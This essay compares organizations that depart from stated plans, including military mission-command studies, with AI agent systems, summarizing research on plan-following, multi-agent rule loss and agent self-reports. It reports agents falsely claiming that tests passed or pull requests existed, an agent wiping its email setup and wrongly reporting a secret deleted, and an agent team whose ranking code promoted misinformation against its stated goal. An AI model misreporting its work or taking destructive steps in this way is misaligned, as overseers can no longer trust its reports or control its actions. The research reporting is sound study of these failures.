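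Too much freedom can be as damaging as too little. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades objectives and left them largely alone. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought to capture a position. Dayan later regretted the lack of control.

Bungay's argument is therefore best read as a warning about a common situation, in which leaders instruct competent people who know more than they do. He bases it on historical cases and reasoning, which don't establish how often companies are in that situation.

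### How often do subordinates act as the commander wants?

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested whether a statement of intent guides people once the plan has failed. The commander and four company commanders from each of four U.S. Army battalions took part.

The researchers gave each battalion commander a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and explained them back to him. Up to this point, everyone followed the army's normal procedure.

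An investigator read all the orders and invented two events for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its task, although it could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do. Without having heard his answers, the company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

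This produced 32 decisions (16 company commanders with two events each). The battalion commanders accepted 17 as matches, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods thought six of these should not count. In three, the company commander stayed in place because he had misread the situation, and this happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the match rate is 11 out of 32, or 34%.

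The stricter figure is arguably too strict. If subordinates are free to choose the means, a different action that serves the same purpose should count as success. Excluding only the three coincidences gives 14 out of 32, or 44%.

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first established where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others went wrong in several ways:

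- Most did not refer to the intent statement at all.
- Some made tactical errors. One ordered a move that his company could not have completed in the time available.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but did not take it into account.
- Some stuck to their assigned task even when an event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the whole operation.

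In some cases, the two commanders also disagreed about what a standard military term such as "delay" meant. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were not clearly better at matching their superiors' intent.

Shattuck and Woods partly blamed the battalion commanders, whose intent statements often described a method in detail, which is no use once something blocks that method. They recommended that commanders describe the range of acceptable results and check subordinates' understanding with hypothetical events.

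The study covered only 32 decisions. Even if they were independent of one another, 17 matches would be consistent with a true match rate anywhere from about 36% to 69%. The study also had no comparison group of company commanders who faced the same events without an intent statement, so we can't tell how much the statements helped. If each event had three equally plausible responses, guessing would produce a match about a third of the time.

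The investigator designed every event to defeat the plan, so the match rate also does not show how often company commanders carry out ordinary orders. It does not measure success either, because a company commander who disagreed with his superior may have had the better idea.

### Armies that adopted mission command without practising it

Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) examined how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command. The Australian brigadier Field recounts in *Review Essay* that each did so after a shock: defeat in Vietnam for the Americans, a hard-won victory in the Falklands for the British, and a decline in performance in the 1973 war and later in Lebanon for the Israelis. Shamir found a gap between the doctrine and what officers did in all three armies. Samuels quotes his conclusion that they put mission command into practice "only in some places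 some of the time".

Shamir attributed the gap to each army's culture and circumstances. An army can copy another's manual, but it also needs suitable education, training and promotion policies. Promotion can be an obstacle, according to Samuels, because a commander will keep control if a subordinate's honest mistake could end the commander's career. A 2025 thesis, summarized in Air University's *Mission Command*, argues that senior leaders with a great deal of live battlefield data also find it hard not to micromanage.

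The gap between adopting mission command and using it resembles decoupling, but an army can adopt the idea sincerely and still have officers who are afraid to act on it. General Townsend said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base. In response, the US Army revised its manual in 2019. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, published doubts that new doctrine could cure distrust and fear of risk.

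Field points out that Shamir's account largely stops in the 1990s and covers more recent wars in about 25 pages. The account is good evidence that a gap exists between doctrine and practice, but not of how wide the gap is. How an army treats officers whose initiative fails is a better guide to whether it practises mission command than its manual is.

### What can firms borrow?

A company can easily copy the habit of stating a purpose and asking people to explain back how they plan to achieve it. The bakery's directors could say that they want commuters to be able to buy bread on the way to work, and that every branch must keep its advertised hours, instead of telling all 40 branches to open an hour earlier. A manager next to a station might propose opening at six, while a manager on an empty street might propose staying closed until eight. The directors could then change the second branch's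 advertised hours before any customer arrived to find it closed.

The conditions that make the system work in armies are harder to copy. Soldiers spend much of peacetime practising. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent U.S. Army programme that runs exercises for the army's corps and divisions. Most companies are too busy doing their work to rehearse it. Officers also learn a common doctrine and vocabulary, whereas a company's managers may have learned their trade at several firms. And a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can face a court martial, while an employee who dislikes a strategy can quietly neglect it or resign.

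Bungay proposed a business version of mission command called "directed opportunism". David Hurst, who reviewed Bungay's book for strategy+business, thought the imaginary management meetings were its least satisfactory part. He suspected that companies would have to train people as rigorously as the German General Staff or Toyota did.

Shattuck and Woods's results support his caution. Their officers had years of training, a written intent and two weeks of preparation, yet matched their superiors only about half the time at best. A company that only circulates a statement of purpose shouldn't expect its managers to do better in comparable situations. But companies have some advantages, since a branch manager can usually telephone head office when something unexpected happens, and can try a new opening time for a week without risking anyone's life.

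Rehearsal may also take little time. Army researchers tried a scenario exercise on 166 soldiers in 49 teams and found that after two hours the teams agreed more closely about their commander's intent. The bakery's directors could do something similar by writing down what they would do if an oven failed on the morning of a large office order, then asking their managers the same question.

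## Do AI systems built from several agents do what they say?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can act as well as write. A composite AI system consists of several agents, or of separate planning and acting components, working on one task. For example, a manager agent might divide up a programming job, other agents write the code, and another review it. In these systems, as in companies, one part often writes the plan and another carries it out.

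These systems produce three kinds of statement. A *plan* sets out the steps to come. A *goal or rule*, such as a spending limit, is meant to apply to everything the system does, and often comes from its developer or user. A *report* describes work already done. If the bakery chain used agents to order its flour, they could follow their plan exactly but still break the directors' spending limit and then report the wrong quantity.

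Researchers can compare what an agent says with what it does more easily than Mintzberg's group could at the Film Board, because the software that runs the agent logs each command. But many experiments test one model working alone, and their results may not hold for several agents working together.

### Plans for a single action

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had single models bid in simulated auctions. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, all now old. Each of three bidders learned what the item was worth to it, between $0 and $49, wrote a short plan and then made a sealed bid. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. The best strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, since a lower bid can lose the auction but can't reduce the price you pay.

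When a plan included a dollar amount, the bid nearly always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across the four models. Plans to bid below, at or above the item's value matched the actual bid 83 to 98% of the time. The models still bid badly, but many of the errors were already in their plans. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which would make sense if winners paid their own bids.

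The models' stated reasons were less informative than their stated amounts. When the instructions explained that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the explanation. When the instructions told models to consider the worst case, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve. Anyone judging the two sets of instructions by the reasoning in the plans would have wrongly preferred the second.

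A plan to bid $23 is also about as easy to keep as a plan can be, because the model writes its bid straight after the plan and nothing changes in between.

### Plans with many steps

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested longer plans on four standard sets of tasks: chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). A single model, not a team, planned and acted in separate stages. It first wrote a plan, then received that plan as text and carried out the task, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next.

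The researchers counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though it could take extra actions in between. The table shows the share of plans kept.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
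| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Agents followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of plans with up to three steps, 39% of those with four or five, 31% of those with six or seven and 10% of those with eight to ten. These rates are roughly what would result if the agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, regardless of the plan's length. It would then follow 64% of two-step plans, 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans. The long plans may therefore have failed mostly because they had more steps to miss. In the household tasks the rate fell faster, to about 1% or less for plans of eight to ten steps, so length itself seems to have caused some additional failures there.

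All these figures are rough because, even with a complete log, it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. When two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software that produced the table agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agents appear to follow their plans more closely if one counts steps instead of whole plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps.

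This figure has errors in both directions. The researchers sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another counted as following its plan. But they used an AI model to extract the planned steps from the agents' text, and about a fifth of those steps were ones the agent had not said it would take. Some sessions also had two plans, a task list written early and a later description of the next few steps, and the two overlapped only slightly.

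The planned share was 13%. A typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, because a step such as "fix the login page" can take ten commands. Even an agent that did everything it planned could have listed only about a tenth of its actions in advance, so the low share doesn't mean that the agents mostly improvised.

Straying from the plan was not a sign of bad work, either. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove code from agents that had strayed further. An agent often plans before it has read all the relevant code, so it may find out halfway through that a step is unnecessary.

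### When software enforces the plan

In another part of their experiment, Oota and colleagues used software to make the agent use its plan in one of four ways. The agent followed a fixed plan, revised the rest of the plan after each step, split the task into sub-goals for separate workers all running on the same model, or tried several plans and chose the best result. The table shows how DeepSeek-V4 did on the household tasks.

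| How the agent used its plan | Tasks with the whole plan completed | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Plan revised after each step | 100% | 63.3% |
| Sub-goals handed to workers | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Several plans tried | 98.5% | 91.8% |

The model succeeded in 44% of the tasks with no plan and in 48% when it received its plan only as text. Writing a plan therefore barely helped unless the software also used the plan.

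However, success did not depend on finishing the plan. The agent finished its plan least often when it used sub-goals, partly because those plans were about twice as long as the fixed ones, yet it succeeded at 84% of the tasks. It always finished the plans it could revise, which is easy when the plan changes to fit events, but it failed at more than a third of the tasks.

Trying several plans worked best in this table, but it also gave the agent several attempts. When the researchers allowed three retries with sub-goals, success rose from 84% to 96%.

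The gains were smaller elsewhere. In the software repairs, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 38% of the time without a plan, 36% with a plan as text and 44% with the best of the four methods. On Mind2Web, its best method did no better than working without a plan. Software can make an agent keep to a plan's structure but can't make the plan good. An AI judge's ratings of the plans were only weakly related to success.

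### Rules that a team drops

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared multi-agent teams with single agents running on the same model, and checked whether each followed Anthropic's published rules for how its Claude models should behave. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They set 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client whose situation was based on a real American enforcement case. One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from poorer borrowers who kept refinancing their loans. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Every task put a business goal in conflict with an ethical one, so the results don't show how the teams behave in ordinary work.

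Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the rules. AI graders scored the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused the job more often, which earned them full marks for ethics, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. Without them it was 2.27 points.

AI graders might prefer cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know whether a team had written a proposal, and were asked to judge what would happen if someone carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was in the same direction but somewhat smaller with human raters. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how well different raters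 would have agreed.

The main cause seems to have been the division of work. A single agent saw the whole problem. In a team, a manager agent split the job into parts, and any rule it left out of an agent's instructions tended to get lost. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. Some agents that objected got no answer, and the other agents then stopped including them in emails.

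The teams kept losing the same detail, the ethical limit. This differs from a message that loses random details on its way down a hierarchy. Asking each agent to repeat its instructions would therefore not have restored the limit; the manager agent would have had to copy it into every part of the job.

One team of AI agents built a news recommender that worked against one of the team's written goals. Its task was to choose 50 articles that would get as many views as possible, with less than 5% misinformation. One agent wrote the README, a file that explains what a program does, and listed minimizing the spread of misinformation as a goal. But another agent wrote the ranking code, which moved articles up the list if they were more likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles. A single agent with the same task also broke the limit, with 20%, but its code penalized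 misinformation, as described in its README.

The gap between this README and the code resembles the unplanned decoupling that Crilly, Zollo and Hansen found in multinational companies. Neither agent could see the other's work, so the contradiction could have arisen without anyone intending it. The ranking may have been an honest mistake, because listing the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a tool for fact-checkers. Someone who had only the README would have badly mispredicted what the program recommended, though one case can't show how often teams contradict their own documents.

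The researchers tried 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines, and neither the number of agents nor the reporting lines strongly affected the scores. The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap in the hospital task almost disappeared. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

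Shen and colleagues found large gaps between single agents and teams with Claude Sonnet 4, but not with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low on ethics as teams did, and GPT-5 mini teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The study therefore doesn't establish that teams generally follow rules less well than single agents. But developers can't infer how a team will behave from testing the model alone, since the same upgrade nearly closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in a third.

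### Reports of finished work

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to a shared chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents could talk to one another but were not a team, because they had no common task.

A researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup, lost access to its email, and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. In another case, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying.

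The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their cases don't show how often agents misreport their work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar false reports in everyday coding. One agent reported that all tests passed, although its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code, but its log contained no command to create one. Agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions is not a fault in itself, because a report that listed all 59 actions of a typical session would be nearly as long as the log.

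It is harder to say how common the false claims are. The researchers used an AI model to check claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, and a person who read the same logs accepted 36. The 99 claims were not a random sample, so neither figure estimates how often agents' claims are true. But the comparison is a good reason to check some of the work of any AI model used to audit another.

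The reports were also biased towards the plan. For each session, the researchers measured whether the report's sequence of actions fitted the plan or the log better. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. If this is right, a manager who reads only the reports will overestimate the follow-through rate, much like one who relies on executives' memories.

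But part of that correlation is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The report can therefore match the plan better than it matches the log only when the agent has dropped or reordered steps. Better evidence comes from the sessions with the largest departures, where the typical report did match the abandoned plan better than it matched the log. The researchers couldn't tell why. A model may have learned to write tidy accounts, or it may use the plan as an outline for its summary.

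### Reports of work in progress

Many systems use an agent's own progress reports to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a run in which a model was supposed to fix a customer's internet connection. The model measured a speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200, and reported that it was done. The software then stopped.

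Researchers tested how accurately agents report their own progress by having single models handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software determined the true stage from the changes the model had made. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable label 91 to 99% of the time before they acted and 87 to 89% of the time after they finished, but only 6 to 12% of the time when the task was partly done.

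Most of these errors understated progress. Among the models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels were for an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task complete too soon. Some of the errors may come from the labels themselves, because an agent that has taken one action and is about to take another could reasonably call itself ready to act.

The newer GPT-6 Astra correctly judged unfinished tasks to be unfinished every time, once the researchers allowed for a formatting problem. But it recognized only 48% of completed tasks as complete. These errors would waste time in a composite system, since other agents might keep working on a finished job. A premature claim of completion is usually worse, because it can end the work before anyone notices that the task is unfinished.

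Wang and colleagues recommend that software not rely on a model's reports alone to decide when to stop. For the internet connection, the software could compare the measured speed with the required speed. This is harder for a task such as writing a good business proposal, where no simple measurement shows that the work is finished.

### When agents check one another

Having one agent check another's work helps only if the checker looks at the right evidence. Shen and colleagues studied software teams in which agents had to approve one another's code. The reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the new code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced way of ranking news articles approved another agent's proposal that maximized misinformation.

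Agents can also agree because they rely on the same source. Shapira and colleagues posed as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, and emailed them a warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly dismissed the email as a trick, but they confirmed this by asking the chat account whether it still belonged to their owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then congratulated each other on reaching the same conclusion. Because both had relied on the same account, their shared conclusion was no more reliable than one agent's alone.

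Doug was more useful to Mira when Doug had evidence of its own. A researcher had separately asked each agent to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had agreed. When the two compared notes, Doug pointed out that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both of them, starting with harmless questions. Mira, which had seen only the requests made to it, said it would stop accepting such requests from that person.

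## Should organizations shape what we expect of AI systems' stated goals?

Researchers have studied organizations for far longer than they have studied AI agents, so it is tempting to apply what they learned to AI. A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Capable composites, such as companies and governments, often depart from the goals they state.
2. Some AI systems are composites too.
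3. The stated goals of these AI systems are therefore weak guides to what they will do.

The first premise is well supported for human organizations. In the studies of share repurchases, climate targets and other announcements, organizations carried out between half and four-fifths of what they had announced. The second premise is true by definition. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because AI systems may lack whatever makes organizations depart from their goals. A stated goal can also be a useful guide even if organizations often abandon it, as with the retailers' foreign shops.

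AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses organizations to test a different argument, that advanced AI systems will have goals, most of which would be disastrous for humanity, and will be capable enough to achieve them. The argument works about as well for corporations, yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. Someone could reply that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough, but then the argument about AI has to include these differences.

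Anyone who reasons from organizations to AI should likewise say which features of organizations cause them to depart from their plans, and check whether AI systems share those features.

### Does capability make an entity less coherent?

Organizations may depart from their goals partly because they are so capable. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour looks less like the pursuit of a single, consistent set of goals. If the theory is right, capable AI systems should also depart from their goals.

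Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 people who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the theory. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

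These rankings are opinions, and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Simple things are also easier to describe as pursuing one goal. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing, whereas a large company does so much that an outsider may miss how its activities fit together.

The choice of organizations could even have created the correlation. Suppose half of all organizations are smart and half are coherent, with no link between the two, and that an organization becomes well known if it is at least one of these. Out of 100 organizations, 75 will be well known. Of these, all 25 that aren't smart will be coherent, but only 25 of the 50 smart ones will be. Someone who lists only well-known organizations would find that smart ones are less often coherent, although this isn't true of organizations in general.

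Even if the rankings are accurate, coherence is different from the power to reach goals. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superhuman AI was unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman effectiveness. A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected in a comment that, by this reasoning, a more powerful agent could never harm a weaker one, because the more powerful agent would be less coherent. People can build a road over an ant nest even if they are less coherent than ants.

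Sohl-Dickstein partly allowed for this by suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. A company with 1,000 times one person's capability could waste 90% of it on internal conflict and still apply 100 times as much as that person.

The survey is also only indirectly relevant to stated goals, because nobody ranked the entities by whether they did what they said they would, and most of the organisms on the list can't state a goal.

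### Dividing errors into systematic and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave AI models each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 100% if its results vary but are right on average.

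For software repairs, they scored each test as 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. If a model's code passes a certain test in 80% of attempts, its average score is 0.8, so bias² is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and the error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so one can read it as the chance that a model that has just failed the test would pass on another attempt.

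The other tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

Their most robust finding was that random error made up a larger share of total error on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. Random error again made up a larger share in the longer attempts, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

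The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Both kinds of error shrank as model size increased, but bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models' grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

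Setting a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, even though attempts that happened to run long had more of it. Averaging several answers worked better, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. If bias² and variance start out equal, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter, which lowers error-incoherence to 20%. Several agents in a composite system could pool their answers, but this is often impractical when they act, because an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other versions.

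### What random errors say about aims

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, and an excellent model whose few errors are random is almost completely incoherent.

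In the software tests, if a model's pass rate on one test rises from 50% to 99%, it fails a fiftieth as often, but its error-incoherence also rises from 50% to 99%. Error-incoherence doesn't always rise with skill, however, since larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions.

RobertM also argued that a lack of ability is different from a wrong aim. A small model that keeps missing the lowest point of the surface isn't aimed at some other point. This is a good objection to treating every consistent error as evidence of a misplaced goal.

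One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues also revised their summary. They now describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and acknowledge that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

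*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the finding about long reasoning may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a longer one can support any of them. This could well be true, but the cause matters less for forecasting, because someone who relies on a model for long tasks needs to know that its results will vary.

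Random errors are weak evidence about what a system is aiming at. A model that pursued a wrong goal throughout these tasks would tend to repeat the same errors, so scattered errors are some evidence against this. But errors on one task may have nothing to do with an aim that affects another. A salesperson who always steers customers towards the most expensive product may still make random mistakes in arithmetic. Varied actions can also serve a single aim, as when a poker player bluffs at random to stay unpredictable.

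Hägele and colleagues worried about badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward a model for the wrong thing, it may learn to pursue it consistently, much like employees whose company rewards A while hoping for B. The researchers believed that their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their results can't show how common such problems are.

### How similar are organizations and composite AI systems?

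Some writers expect firms run by AI to be much more unified than human ones. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of an AI all serving one person's intentions would greatly reduce coordination costs. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google in which copies of the chief executive replace the 30,000 middle managers and run everything from a single vision. On this view, everyone in the firm would work only for its goals.

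These are predictions about future systems, but they identify a real difference between managers and AI agents. The middle managers Guth and Macmillan studied worked against strategies that threatened their interests, while an AI agent has no career or bonus to protect. The table compares this and other causes of departures from plans.

| In organizations | In composite AI systems |
|---|---|
| Managers protect their careers and budgets | Agents have neither, but training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour |
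| People understand the same instruction differently | Copies of one model may understand it more similarly, but they often receive different information |
| Each unit sees only part of the work | Each agent may see only its own part |
| Owners, customers and regulators want different things | Developers, users and other agents may give conflicting instructions |
| Head office often doesn't know what branches do | Software can log every action, though someone still has to check the logs |
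| Employees can ignore a rule | Software can block some forbidden actions, but not a badly judged proposal |

In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 followed Anthropic's rules less closely than single agents did, even though all the agents in a team ran on the same model and had no careers. Self-interest is therefore not necessary for a group to depart from its rules, and dividing the work can be enough. Research on how information gets lost in organizations is thus probably more relevant to AI than research on office politics.

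But when the researchers scored OpenAI's models against the company's published rules, teams and single agents differed in only some of the scenarios.

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) at Isotopes AI, a company that builds systems of AI agents, describe a typical way for agents to lose information. One agent assumes that a company's financial year ends in December, and another assumes March. Neither can see the other's work, and the agent that combines their results can't see either assumption. The paper proposes a remedy borrowed from companies, in which some agents plan, others do the work, and critics can veto the result.

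They also recommend using models from several developers, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. If two critics each miss 10% of errors, 1% will get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% will when they miss the same ones.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested their system in 522 working sessions and report that it caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. They were evaluating their own company's product. Catching errors is also different from keeping a team to its stated goal, since an agent may check a chart for mistakes without checking whether anyone should have made it.

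Studying organizations can thus help developers anticipate what could go wrong in a composite AI system, but it is a poor way to estimate how often. The fact that 61% of companies met their 2020 emissions targets is almost no help in predicting how often a team of agents will keep to a spending limit. Developers can measure that directly by running the team many times.

### How much should a stated goal change a forecast?

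Suppose an observer thinks an AI system has a 50% chance of pursuing a certain goal, and then learns that the system states that goal. How much the observer should change the estimate depends on how often systems that pursue the goal state it, and how often systems that don't pursue it state it anyway. The table shows two cases, each with 100 systems that pursue the goal and 100 that don't.

| | Pursue the goal and state it | State it without pursuing it | Chance that a system that states the goal pursues it |
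|---|---|---|---|
| Most systems state it anyway | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 ÷ 140 = 57% |
| Few state it without pursuing it | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% |

Systems that pursue the goal state it equally often in both cases, but the statement raises the chance that a system pursues the goal from 50% to only 57% in the first case and to 89% in the second. It multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, in the first case and by 80 ÷ 10, or 8, in the second.

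The result also depends on what the observer already knew. If only 10% of such systems pursue the goal, the statement raises the chance to 13% in the first case and 47% in the second. If the observer had already put the chance at 95% based on logs of similar tasks, the statement would raise it to 96% or 99%. A statement therefore adds little to a forecast when the logs already provide strong evidence that the system will pursue the goal, even if systems rarely make the statement falsely.

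Many stated goals of AI systems probably resemble the first case, because stating a goal takes almost no effort. If a developer puts "be honest" into every agent's instructions, honest and dishonest agents will have the same stated goal, so reading it doesn't help to tell them apart. The instruction may still make agents more honest. To find out, the developer would have to run the same tasks with and without it and compare what the agents do. In this respect, stated goals are much easier to study in AI systems than in companies, because a company's directors can't rerun last year without their mission statement.

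Developers can estimate the figures in the table in a similar way. They could collect many runs and have people judge from the logs whether the system pursued the goal, without seeing what it had stated, since that might influence their verdicts. They could then count how often the system had stated the goal in the runs where it pursued it and in the runs where it didn't. The figures would hold only for similar tasks, and they could be misleading if the system behaved differently when it detected a test.

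### Two hasty conclusions

A harmless stated goal doesn't show that an AI system is safe. Dangerous systems may state harmless goals about as often as safe ones do, and if so, the statement is hardly evidence of safety. A system can also actually pursue the harmless goal it states and cause damage along the way, for example by deleting files to free up storage. The actions the software permits and the system's behavior in earlier tasks should usually count for more than its stated goal.

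A system that departs from its stated goals may still have a direction. A composite AI system can depart from its goals in a regular pattern, as the National Film Board did when it regularly made feature films though its managers never planned to. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, such departures would be bias rather than variance.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment with news recommenders, for example, single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines written entirely in capitals, in 30 of 50 runs. Teams relied on a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50 runs, although the researchers hadn't told them to leave the safeguards out. Someone who expected the next team to follow this pattern would have been right about three times in four.
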